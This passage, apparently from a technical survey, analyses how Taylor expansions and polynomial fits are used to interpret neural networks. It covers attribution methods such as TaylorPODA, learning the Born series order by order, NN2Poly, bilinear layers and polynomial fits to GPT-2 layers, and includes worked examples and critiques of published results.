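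The corrected weights also change the assessment of gradient × input. Deng and colleagues fault it for ignoring the higher-order terms, but relative to the baseline series it counts them too many times, which violates full sharing. Even under their reading it should fail that test, since no feature would receive the joint terms.

A second difficulty is that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks. Deng and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that softplus networks can stand in, but the example max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows the limits of this substitute. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the value before activation rises from −1 to 1, a distance of 2. The Taylor series of softplus around −1 has radius of convergence √(1 + π²/β²), which exceeds 2 only if β is below about 1.8. At such a β, softplus differs from the ReLU by more than 0.38 at the bend, a large error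 for a function whose output at (1, 1) is 1. A larger β reduces this error, but the series then diverges at the input and cannot be used for attribution.

The attribution scores are stable even where the Taylor terms that are supposed to explain them are not. In this example, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give each feature ½ when calculated directly from the ReLU function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the integrated-gradients scores of a softplus network approach those of the ReLU network as β grows, as long as the line from the baseline to the input does not run along a kink.

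The theorems cover only one layer at a time for five of the six methods that pass scores backwards through the network. The exception is the ε-rule, but its theorem relies on the rule being equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, and the expansion does not apply to those networks.

Applying a rule layer by layer generally gives the terms different weights than applying it to the whole network at once. For instance, suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂², and the output is (h₁ + h₂)². At (1, 1), the output is 4. DeepLIFT Rescale divides it equally between h₁ and h₂ and passes each half down, so both inputs score 2. Integrated gradients agrees with DeepLIFT Rescale within each layer, but when applied to the whole network, x₁² + 2x₁x₂² + x₂⁴, it gives 1.67 to x₁ and 2.33 to x₂.

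More generally, the result cannot extend to whole networks because no fixed set of weights on the Taylor terms could reproduce the scores of LRP or DeepLIFT. The terms depend only on the function the network computes, whereas the scores also depend on how the network computes it, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note for DeepLIFT.

Deng and colleagues tested their formulas for the other methods on two models trained on handwritten digits, a second-order polynomial and a three-layer network with sigmoid activations. They calculated the scores from the first- and second-order terms alone and compared them with the scores the methods produced. On the polynomial, the errors were zero apart from about 0.1% due to numerical integration. On the network, they were 0.8% for integrated gradients, 1.2% for the Shapley value and 2.5% for occlusion. These errors are small, but the baseline was the input itself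 plus random noise, and two orders are much more likely to suffice over that distance than between a photograph and a black image. The reported error of zero for gradient × input is uninformative because its formula is identical to the method.

### TaylorPODA: fitting the shares to each input

If the series does not fix the shares, one can treat them as adjustable. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, keep the requirements that own terms go to their feature, that joint terms stay within their set and that the scores add up to the output. Within these limits they choose the shares separately for each input. Their formula starts from occlusion and takes back the excess:

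aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i) − Σ_{S∋i, |S|>1} (1 − ξᵢ,S) D(S).

D(S) is the dividend of the set S, and ξᵢ,S is the share of it assigned to feature i. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each set. In the running example, occlusion gives scores of 6 and 4. If x₁'s share is w, the formula subtracts 4(1 − w) from the first score and 4w from the second, which again leaves 2 + 4w and 4 − 4w. The Shapley value corresponds to w = ½ and integrated gradients to w = ⅓.

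To pick the shares, Tang and colleagues draw sixteen random candidates and keep the best by a measure called AUP. To compute it, they restore the features in order of the size of their scores and add up the distances between the expected output and f(x) after each step. A low total means the highest-ranked features quickly recover the output. AUP comes from WeightedSHAP, a 2022 variant of the Shapley value that also adapts its weights to each input, but whose scores need not add up to the output.

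Tang and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets, with tasks such as classifying tumours and predicting house prices. They trained small networks with smooth activations and explained the networks' predictions for 100 held-out cases from each dataset. The table gives the average AUP, where lower is better.

| Data | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
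| Rice varieties | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic survival | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone age | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California house prices | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete strength | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

TaylorPODA beat SHAP on all six tasks and WeightedSHAP on two. The advantage over SHAP is unsurprising, since TaylorPODA selects its shares by AUP and SHAP does not. Two related measures that the search did not optimize give a more independent check. On the three regression tasks, predictions from the top-ranked features had a lower squared error with TaylorPODA than with SHAP, for instance 0.00026 against 0.00062 for abalone. On the three classification tasks, the differences were at most 0.01, and all the methods scored above 0.94. Tang and colleagues did not compare TaylorPODA with the best of sixteen random rankings, a comparison that would show how much of the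 gain comes from the search alone.

A deeper problem is that AUP depends only on the ranking of the features. In the running example, restoring x₁ first leaves an error of 4 and restoring x₂ first leaves an error of 6, so AUP is better when x₁ ranks first, which happens for any w above ¼. The scores 3.2 and 2.8 are therefore as good by AUP as 5.6 and 0.4, and which pair the user sees depends on the random draw. The search can improve the ranking, but it gives no grounds for the sizes of the scores, which are the point of dividing up the output.

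TaylorPODA is also less closely tied to Taylor series than its name suggests. It calculates outputs for masked inputs, not derivatives, and it replaces masked features with an average over data instead of a fixed baseline, so its dividends are generally not sums of Taylor terms. Because it needs no derivatives, it also runs on models without a Taylor series. Tang and colleagues applied it to ReLU networks and to XGBoost, which combines decision trees, and it again had a lower AUP than SHAP on all six datasets.

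The number of dividends doubles with each additional feature, so the full method can't be computed for images. For 28 × 28 pixel digits, Tang and colleagues limited the correction to sets of features up to a maximum size. The resulting maps resembled those of SHAP and highlighted the gaps on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8. But for larger sets, the shortened formula gives every member the whole dividend, as occlusion does. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a maximum size of two, each feature scores 1, so the scores add up to 3 although the output is 1.

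They expect this error to be small because most dividends of large sets are close to zero, as they found for a network trained on the house prices. In an image, however, the many tiny dividends can still add up. Their upper bound doesn't guarantee a small error, because it wrongly assumes that shrinking each dividend cannot increase the size of their sum. For example, dividends of 1 and −1 add up to 0, but if they are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, they add up to 0.8.

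## Learning a perturbation series one order at a time

The methods so far divide the terms of a trained network's series among the inputs. They don't check whether those terms match the process that produced the training data, which is possible only when the true series is known. Kaspschak and Meißner used quantum scattering, where physicists worked out the perturbation series long ago. They posted the study in 2020 and published a revised version with a new design in *Physical Review Research* in 2021.

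### The Born series as a Taylor series

Suppose that a slow particle passes a centre of force whose influence ends at a distance ρ. The potential V(r) describes the force at each distance r and is negative if the force attracts. At low energy, a single number, the scattering length a₀, determines the scattering. It is zero without a potential and negative for weak attraction. An exact calculation requires solving the Schrödinger equation separately for each potential. The Born series instead adds up scattering events:

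T = V + VG₀V + VG₀VG₀V + …

Here T describes the whole process and yields a₀, while G₀ describes free travel between two scattering events. The particle scatters once in the first term, twice in the second, and so on.

A network needs a finite list of inputs, so Kaspschak and Meißner sample the potential at d evenly spaced points. Let Uₙ be the value at point n, in units that absorb the particle's mass and the range ρ. The scattering length, in units of ρ, is then

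a₀ = (1/d³) Σₙ n²Uₙ − (1/d⁵) Σₙ Σₘ n·m·min(n, m) UₙUₘ + …

The Born series is a power series in the inputs around U = 0. A function has only one such series at a given point, so the Born series is the Taylor series of a₀. The zero potential is a root point, where the true gradient has entries n²/d³ and the true Hessian has entries −2nm·min(n, m)/d⁵.

The series can be compared with an exact result for a square well, a potential with the same depth u everywhere inside its range. The exact scattering length is 1 − tan(√u)/√u, and the first two terms of the series are −u/3 and −2u²/15. At u = 0.5, the first term gives −0.167, the first two together give −0.200, and the exact value is −0.208. The series converges only up to u = π²/4 ≈ 2.47, where the scattering length becomes infinite. Physicists call this the unitary limit, the subject of Kaspschak and Meißner's companion paper, *How machine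 learning conquers the unitary limit* (2021).

### An earlier search for the series in a network's weights

In *Visualizing Neural Network Developing Perturbation Theory*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the Born series inside a network. They trained ReLU networks on 30,000 random potentials with 64 sample points each. After training on shallow potentials, nearly all the active neurons in the first layer had weights proportional to n², so each of them computed the first Born term. Training on deeper potentials produced additional weight patterns, which they fitted with a mixture of the n² pattern and the main pattern in the second Born term. They concluded that the network develops perturbation theory order by order.

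The evidence for the second order is weaker than the evidence for the first, because the two patterns have similar shapes. Wu and colleagues themselves found that one can replace the other with little error. Kaspschak and Meißner object that the argument also depends on ReLU activations and on a penalty for large weights during training, so they compare derivatives instead of weights, which works for any smooth network.

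The similarity of the patterns led Wu and colleagues to a useful formula, a₀ ≈ a⁽¹⁾/(1 + 1.2a⁽¹⁾), where a⁽¹⁾ is the first Born term in units of the range. They fitted the number 1.2 to data, and it is also the exact ratio of the second term to the square of the first for a square well. The formula worked well even where a₀ was ten times as large as a⁽¹⁾. For a square well, it becomes infinite at u = 2.5, close to the true value of 2.47, whereas a truncated series stays finite at every depth because it is a polynomial.

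### Derivatives as trees

To read the Taylor coefficients off a deep network, one has to differentiate through all its layers. Kaspschak and Meißner organize the resulting terms like Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to list the terms of a perturbation series. The basic piece is the propagator, which multiplies the weight w of a connection by a derivative of the activation function a in the neuron below it:

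D⁽ᵖ⁾ = w · a⁽ᵖ⁾(z).

Here z is the neuron's value before activation and p is the order of the derivative. A first-order propagator is the factor that scales a small change as it passes through one neuron and along one connection. A vertex belongs to one input. To compute it, multiply the propagators along each path from that input through the network, then add the products.

The first derivative has a single vertex and is the same sum over paths that backpropagation computes. For the second derivative with respect to inputs k and l, two paths start separately, meet at some hidden neuron q and continue to the output as one. Written out for an output Y,

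∂ₖ∂ₗY = Σ_q B_q a″(z_q) · ∂ₖz_q · ∂ₗz_q,

where B_q is the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron q. The neuron where the paths meet contributes the curvature a″ of its activation, through a second-order propagator. In the diagram, this propagator is an arrow between two vertices. If the paths meet only in the last hidden layer, the two vertices stand side by side without an arrow.

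A network that multiplies two numbers is a simple example. One hidden neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)², another computes (x₁ − x₂)², and the output is a quarter of their difference, which equals x₁x₂. The second derivative of a square is 2, so the first neuron contributes ¼ · 2 · 1 · 1 = ½ to the mixed derivative. The second neuron contributes −¼ · 2 · 1 · (−1) = ½, and the two contributions add up to 1.

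Three paths can all meet at one neuron, or two can meet first and the third can join later. Any of the three pairs can meet first, so there are four cases in total. Four paths have 26 cases and six have 2,752. Unlike Feynman diagrams, which can contain loops, these diagrams are always trees, because signals in the network only move forward and paths stay together once they have met. In a network with one hidden layer, the paths can meet only in that layer, so there is one case at each order.

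The diagrams include paths that run through different neurons before they meet. HOPE, a fast method, leaves these paths out. Kaspschak and Meißner checked the first-order formula in the 2020 version by changing each input slightly and measuring the output. The results differed by about a thousandth of the coefficients' size. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) instead uses such diagrams to calculate averages over the random weights of wide networks.

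### Train, read off, subtract, repeat

The method works through the series one order at a time:

1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the scattering length from the sampled potential.
2. Average the networks' derivatives at U = 0 and read off the leading order, here the gradient.
3. Subtract the first-order term from every training target.
4. Train a second ensemble on what is left, where the second-order term is now the largest, and read off its Hessian.

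One could continue to the third order in the same way. The subtraction is necessary because training does little to make a network learn a small term accurately next to a large one. In the 2020 version, Kaspschak and Meißner first tried to extract the second-order term from the original ensemble. They fitted the known formula to each network's Hessian, but the sign of the coefficient varied between networks. They obtained (−1.76 ± 11.34) × 10⁻⁹, whereas the theory gives −0.93 × 10⁻⁹.

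The table shows the results after the subtraction. All networks use GELU activations. The first-order coefficients of the 2020 version have their signs reversed to match the convention above.

| | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample points | 64 | 32 |
| Networks per ensemble | 20 | 100 |
| Training and test potentials | 40,000 and 4,000 | 30,000 and 3,000 |
| Average test error, first ensemble | 0.030% | 0.152% |
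| Average test error, second ensemble | 0.501% | 0.438% |
| First-order coefficient | 3.869 ± 0.030 | 2.834 ± 0.169 |
| Theory | 3.815 (× 10⁻⁶) | 3.052 (× 10⁻⁵) |
| Second-order coefficient | −7.18 ± 1.27 | −2.25 ± 1.63 |
| Theory | −9.31 (× 10⁻¹⁰) | −2.98 (× 10⁻⁸) |

Finally, Kaspschak and Meißner combined the gradient of the first ensemble with the Hessian of the second into a quadratic formula for the scattering length. In the revised version, the formula was within 3% of the true value for two random shapes of potential when the vector U had a length of at most about 1. Deeper potentials require higher-order terms.

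### How well the method recovered the second order

The first order came out well, with a coefficient in the revised version 7% below the theoretical value. Part of this gap may come from how the two values were compared. In the 2020 version, Kaspschak and Meißner calculated the true scattering lengths for potentials made of flat steps, while the expected coefficient n²/d³ uses the distance at one edge of each step. With 32 steps, averaging over each step instead shifts the best-fitting coefficient by about 4%, up or down depending on which edge is used. The combined formula is accurate to 3%, which suggests that the true gap is smaller than 7%, because the first order accounts for nearly all of the output when the potential is weak.

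The second-order coefficient is much less certain. Its uncertainty is about 70% of its value, and if the networks' coefficients are roughly normally distributed, about one in twelve has the wrong sign. The average also seems to be off. In the 2020 version, the ± is the standard deviation among the networks. If the same holds for the revised version, the average of 100 networks is uncertain by only about 0.16 but differs from the theoretical value by 0.73, an error that training more networks would not remove.

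The accuracy of the combined formula is only weak evidence that the second-order term is correct. For a square well whose vector U has length 1, the second-order term is about 7% of the first-order term, so a second-order coefficient that is a quarter too small changes the result by less than 2%.

The Hessians of both ensembles also have a distinct ridge along the diagonal that is absent from the second Born term, so the networks have the wrong own terms for each sample of the potential. The 2020 version attributes the ridge to overfitting because the training had no penalty on large weights. The revised version, whose training included such a penalty, rules out overfitting and conjectures that a more capable architecture might remove the ridge.

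Another possible cause is the training data. The 2020 version generated the potentials as random walks, so neighbouring samples tend to have similar values. If U₁ and U₂ were always equal, the joint term U₁U₂ and the own terms ½U₁² + ½U₂² would give the same output for every potential, and the training error would be the same whichever the network learned. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also similar, so the split between own and joint terms in an image classifier may be equally arbitrary.

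### Why accurate predictions do not ensure accurate derivatives

Kaspschak and Meißner's explanation for the first ensemble's poor Hessian is incomplete. They argue that the second-order term is so small that it hardly affects the training error. But the scattering lengths in the 2020 version ranged from −0.01 to 0. For square wells in this range, the best formula with only a first-order term would err by about 0.3% on average, ten times the ensemble's test error. The networks must therefore have learned most of the second-order effect on the output, even though their second derivatives at U = 0 were wrong.

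A small error in a function can have large derivatives. Suppose that a network's output differs from the true function by a ripple of 0.001 · sin(30x). The output is off by at most 0.001, but each differentiation multiplies the maximum error by 30, so the slope is off by up to 0.03, the second derivative by up to 0.9 and the fourth by up to 810.

In *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, Koyamada (2026) measured derivative errors in small networks trained only on the values of simple functions. For eˣ between −2 and 2, with 128 training points, the typical error was 0.005 in the function and 0.85 in its second derivative. The largest error in the second derivative was 6.9, almost as large as the highest true value of 7.4. The error was concentrated at the right-hand end of the range, and using up to 512 points did not reliably reduce it. Kaspschak and Meißner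 trained only on attractive potentials, so their expansion point, the zero potential, is also at the end of the training range, where one would expect the derivatives to be poor.

The choice of activation also matters, and the best one for approximating values may be the worst for curvature. *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization* (2023) compared activations on 53 test problems. ReLU and its variants gave the most accurate values and gradients. SiLU, a smooth activation similar to GELU, gave the most accurate Hessians, but no activation made them very accurate.

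More precise training improves the derivatives. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, combined a softplus network with an optimizer that uses second-order information. On 120 equations from physics, this reduced the median error relative to standard networks and training by a factor of 2,100 for the values, 1,400 for the first derivatives and 780 for the second. The gain shrinks with each order but is large enough to show that neural networks do not inherently get derivatives wrong. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that networks exist with nearly any desired values and gradients, although ordinary training may not find them.

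One can also train a network directly on derivatives. *Fast Unconstrained Optimization via Hessian Averaging and Adaptive Gradient Sampling Methods* (2024) and *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks* (2026) both need accurate gradients from a network that replaces a simulation. Each proves an error bound that depends on the network's errors in both values and derivatives. Training on derivatives works for simulations because one can calculate the true derivatives, which a photograph and its label don't provide.

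### Later methods that train on what is left over

As of late 2026, the Born-series study appears to have no direct continuation, but later methods also train networks in sequence. In *Multi-stage Neural Networks* (2023), each network learns the error left by the previous ones, rescaled to a convenient size. According to *Modeling Sampling Distributions of Test Statistics with Autograd* (2024), which uses this method, the combined error can approach 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. *HiPreNets* (2025) adds small networks that correct the regions with the largest remaining errors. In one test, such a correction reduced the largest error by about 11%.

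These methods subtract the whole previous network instead of one term of its series. This makes the predictions more accurate, but the second network then learns a mixture of all orders and doesn't correspond specifically to the second-order term. Kaspschak and Meißner's subtraction gives less accurate predictions but keeps the orders separate.

### Higher orders of an unknown function

For most networks, nobody knows the true series. The scattering problem also has noise-free training targets and a natural expansion point, the zero potential, both of which are rare elsewhere. In the 2020 version, Kaspschak and Meißner subtracted the exact first Born term, which they knew from theory. With an unknown function, one would have to subtract the learned term, including its error. If the learned first-order coefficient were off by 3.5%, the leftover first-order error would exceed the second-order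 term for any square well shallower than about 0.09.

Knowing the theory also helped with the Hessian. With 32 samples, it has 528 distinct entries, which Kaspschak and Meißner summarized in a single coefficient by fitting the known formula. Without that formula, one would have to interpret the noisy entries one by one and could mistake a ridge along the diagonal for a discovery.

Whether a wrong Hessian matters depends on what one wants to explain. The derivatives are correct for the network, including the ridge. Kaspschak and Meißner call the first ensemble's second-order coefficients neither right nor wrong, because the coefficients describe how the networks behave for extremely shallow potentials. To check how a particular model responds to its inputs, one needs the model's own expansion terms, whether or not they match reality. The model's accuracy is not enough to show which inputs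 interact in reality, such as two drugs in a patient.

Retraining the network several times is a practical first check. If the interaction between two features changes sign from one network to the next, as the second-order coefficient did in the first ensemble of 2020, we cannot use it to draw reliable conclusions about the data. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence, because they can share an error. Both ensembles had the same false ridge, and averaging 100 networks did not remove it.

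## Rewriting a trained network as a polynomial

Kaspschak and Meißner combined two orders into a formula that works only for weak potentials. A more ambitious aim is to replace the whole network with a polynomial for every input the network is likely to receive. One could then read the polynomial's coefficients like regression coefficients, as a general description of the model. A Taylor series provides such a polynomial, but it is guaranteed to be exact only at its expansion point. A least-squares fit instead minimizes the average squared error over a distribution of inputs, but it may not be exact anywhere.

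### One point or a whole distribution

A single ReLU unit, max(0, z), shows the difference. It has no Taylor series at z = 0 because of the kink. Its series is z around any positive point and 0 around any negative point. If z has a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic fit is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

| z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
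| Taylor series at z = 1 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Quadratic fit | 1.39 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 5.39 |

The quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output, while the best straight line explains 73%. The fit is poor at ±4, where a standard normal variable almost never falls. The best fit depends on the distribution of z as much as on the unit. If z had a mean of 3, the unit would nearly always be active and the best fit would be close to z.

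A fit can also detect interactions that derivatives at a point miss. For example, no Taylor series of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) contains a product of x₁ and x₂, but the best quadratic fit contains the term 0.22x₁x₂ if the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

The drawback is that the orders no longer mean what they do in a Taylor series. For the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂², with the same kind of inputs, the best linear and quadratic fits are both 3x₁. Since x₂² averages 1, the third-order term acts on average like another x₁ and is absorbed into the first-order term of the fit. The Taylor series at the origin keeps the two terms separate.

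### NN2Poly: composing Taylor series layer by layer

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) uses Taylor series to convert networks with several hidden layers into polynomials. Each unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum u of the inputs. The method replaces the activation with its Taylor series at zero, which for tanh is u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − …, and multiplies out the powers. For example, if u = 0.2 + 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, the cubic term contributes −0.064x₁x₂. The next layer receives weighted sums of these polynomials, which are also polynomials in the original inputs, so the same step applies. To find the coefficient of x₁²x₂, the method lists every way to form this term by multiplying terms of the previous polynomial. Leaving constants aside, these are x₁²x₂ itself, x₁² · x₂, x₁ · x₁x₂ and x₁ · x₁ · x₂.

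The orders multiply from layer to layer, so third-order series in four hidden layers produce a polynomial of order 81. Morala and colleagues therefore discard all terms above a maximum order, which was at most 3 in their tests. They justify this by observing that the coefficients of higher-order terms are usually close to zero.

The series must also stay accurate in every unit. Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and, during training, constrain the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, including its bias, to add up to 1. This keeps both u and tanh(u) between −1 and 1, so the same holds in the next layer. This range lies well within the radius of convergence of tanh. At u = 1, the terms up to u⁷ give 0.746, close to the true value of 0.762, but at u = 2 they give −3.31 instead of 0.96. The R package *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) can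 apply the constraint during training.

One test used networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, trained on 500 data points generated from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one. When the coefficients were averaged over ten constrained networks, the two largest were those of x₂x₃ and x₁, the terms used to generate the data. The polynomials also matched constrained networks trained on Boston house prices.

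A close match between the polynomial and the network is less impressive if the network has learned little. In simulations with up to seven hidden layers, the polynomials tended to match softplus and sigmoid networks better than tanh networks, but only the tanh networks learned the data satisfactorily. The constraint also slows training. It makes the network easier to explain partly by keeping each tanh unit in the range where it is nearly linear, so the polynomial may describe a different function from the one an unconstrained network would have learned.

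The largest test used data on 581,012 plots of forest, with 54 variables per plot and seven forest types to predict. The network predicted the right type 71.7% of the time. A first-order polynomial with 55 coefficients per type chose the same type as the network in 99.34% of the test cases, so the network was very nearly a linear classifier despite its three hidden layers. The second-order polynomial did equally well, but agreement fell to 95.3% at third order.

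Morala and colleagues attribute the drop to the Taylor error, which grows faster at higher orders outside the valid range. But for a single tanh unit, the third-order series is worse than the first-order one only when |u| exceeds about 1.6, which the constraint would prevent. Either the inputs to some units fell outside the intended range, or the error had another source, such as the terms discarded between layers.

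### Categorical inputs: a finite expansion

For some inputs, the series ends by itself. A common way to encode a category, such as the amino acid at one position of a protein, is to use a separate input for each possible value and set one of them to 1 and the others to 0. As in Keevers's series for a model's loss, inputs of 0 or 1 need no higher powers. Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, use this to write each class score z as a finite polynomial:

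z(x) = W + Σᵢ Wᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i<j} Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends for an all-zero baseline, so the expansion is exact even where a Taylor series would diverge. The coefficient Wᵢ is the change in the score when xᵢ alone goes from 0 to 1, which generally differs from the derivative at zero. For tanh(2x), the derivative at zero is 2, but changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.96.

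The coefficients are not unique, because exactly one input per feature equals 1. If the constant is 1 and the coefficients for red and green are 5 and 3, the outputs are 6 and 4. A constant of 5 with coefficients of 1 and −1 gives the same outputs. Zamuner and De Los Rios choose the version in which the coefficients average zero over the categories of each feature, which moves as much as possible into the lower orders. For example, if two yes-or-no features add 4 to the output only when both are "yes", this version splits the 4 into a constant of 1, a contribution of 1 from each feature and a joint term of 1. Functional ANOVA gives the same result when it averages over data in which all categories are equally likely and independent. The low orders are therefore large partly because of this choice.

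Zamuner and De Los Rios tested the expansion on handwritten digits from MNIST, with every pixel reduced to black or white. The network had one hidden layer of 800 tanh units.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Up to second order | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| First order only | 70.5% | 72.5% |

Pairs of pixels were essential, but larger groups added little to the test accuracy. They added more to the accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the higher-order terms partly reflect memorized details.

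They also trained networks to predict each amino acid in the RAS family of proteins from all the others. First-order terms were sufficient at most positions, and second-order terms clearly helped at several. The strongest pairs were mostly close together in the folded protein, although the networks were not given this information. However, these networks squared the output of their only hidden layer, which limited them to second-order terms. The test therefore doesn't show whether proteins require higher orders.

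### Least-squares fits in closed form

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the least-squares polynomial fit to a network with one hidden layer, assuming Gaussian inputs. The formulas use only the network's weights and the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs.

In the linear case, we want the α and β that minimize the average of (f(x) − α − β·x)². Setting the derivatives with respect to α and β to zero gives

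α = E[f(x)] − β·μ and Σβ = Cov(x, f(x)),

where E denotes the average over the inputs. Stein's lemma provides the covariance. For a standard normal variable z with density p, we have p′(z) = −z p(z), so integration by parts gives

E[z g(z)] = −∫ g(z) p′(z) dz = ∫ g′(z) p(z) dz = E[g′(z)].

With several inputs, the lemma becomes Cov(x, f(x)) = Σ E[∇f(x)]. Substituting this into the equation for β cancels Σ and leaves

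β = E[∇f(x)].

The best linear coefficients are therefore the gradient averaged over the whole input distribution, whereas integrated gradients averages it along one line. For a network f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), the gradient of each unit is vⱼwⱼ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Hence

β = Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ Φ(mⱼ/sⱼ),

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and Φ(mⱼ/sⱼ) is the probability that unit j is on. In the example of a single ReLU unit, this probability is ½, which is the slope of the fit.

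For the quadratic case, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an extra input and solve the same least-squares problem. With Gaussian inputs, the quadratic coefficients are half the average Hessian, which is why the fit can detect interactions in a ReLU network. The slope of a ReLU jumps by 1 at the kink, so its average second derivative equals the density of the data there.

To interpret the quadratic part, one writes it as xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q and finds the eigenvectors vₖ and eigenvalues λₖ of Q:

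xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ·x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern that contributes separately, with no cross terms. For x₁x₂, the patterns are the sum and the difference of the two inputs, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. In an image classifier, one can display each pattern as an image. Because the input's match with a pattern is squared, an input that matches the negative of the pattern has the same effect as one that matches the pattern, so the pattern's sign is arbitrary.

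### Linear first, quadratic later

Belrose and Rigg applied the fits to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units at different stages of training on MNIST. The input distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one digit's images. The linear fit became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, most sharply before step 1,000. The quadratic fit's quality stayed about the same, and it still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs at the end of training.

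Belrose and Rigg interpret this as evidence that networks learn polynomials of increasing degree. Their results show one such step, from the first degree to the second, in one small network. They did not fit cubics, so they could not have seen a third stage. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found a comparable increase later in training, but in interaction size rather than degree.

Belrose and Rigg also checked whether the linear fit describes something the network uses. They used its coefficients to calculate the ten directions in pixel space that matter most to the fit, then removed them one by one from the test images. Removing four directions cut the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, left it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits. This is stronger evidence than the explained variance, because the altered images no longer come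 from the distribution used for the fit.

The closed form has practical limits. For MNIST images, the covariance matrix of the pixel products has about 95 billion entries, so Belrose and Rigg calculated the quadratic coefficients for standard normal inputs, where this matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They also measured the 95% on such samples, not on real digits. The formulas cover only one hidden layer, because the activations that enter a second layer are no longer Gaussian.

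### Bilinear layers: quadratic by design

One can avoid the approximation by building the network from quadratic layers. A bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of its inputs for each hidden unit and multiplies them, with no activation function:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such layers with the same eigenvectors, which here describe the layer exactly and require no data. In a digit classifier, the leading eigenvectors resembled strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a few per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. Without regularization, the eigenvectors also picked out stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting.

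Calculating eigenvectors for a layer of a language model requires meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took these from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that decompose activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature became active on negations such as "not" and made positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Input features for negation and input features that favour negative next words affected this output feature strongly through their joint term, but had almost no effect separately. Two eigenvectors approximated the output feature with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but two eigenvectors also approximated most features in larger models with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

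Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, the activation common in current language models. After the same number of passes through the data, the six-layer model had a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Each bilinear layer is quadratic, but the degree can double with every layer, so six in a row can reach degree 64, even before counting attention.

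### Polynomial fits to language models

Ordinary language models have been much harder to approximate than the digit network. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the best linear map to each of the twelve feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. These blocks process each word separately, between the attention layers. The maps explained from 22% to 99.6% of the variance, often with large jumps between neighbouring blocks. This share doesn't depend only on the activation function. The second block was 95% linear in GPT-2 but 45% linear in Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function.

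Even a high share of explained variance can be misleading. For GPT-2's third block, the linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the median output feature's variance, because one feature's very large variance dominated the total.

Whipp then added a quadratic term made from 16 products. It typically explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, and never more than 13 points. For the single ReLU unit with Gaussian input, the quadratic term explains 88% of the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained. Whipp's result rules out a simple quadratic correction, but 16 products are few for a block with 768 inputs, so a larger quadratic correction could still work.

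Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to layers of GPT-2, after reducing the inputs to 50 dimensions. On the words that the linear fit handled worst, the polynomials never explained more than 6% of what that fit had left unexplained in layer 9, or 26% in layer 11. Balogh concludes that the neurons act as switches that send words down different paths, which smooth polynomials cannot imitate. The evidence is weaker at high degrees, because a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients, more than the roughly 10,000 words in the test, so the fits may have failed for lack of data.

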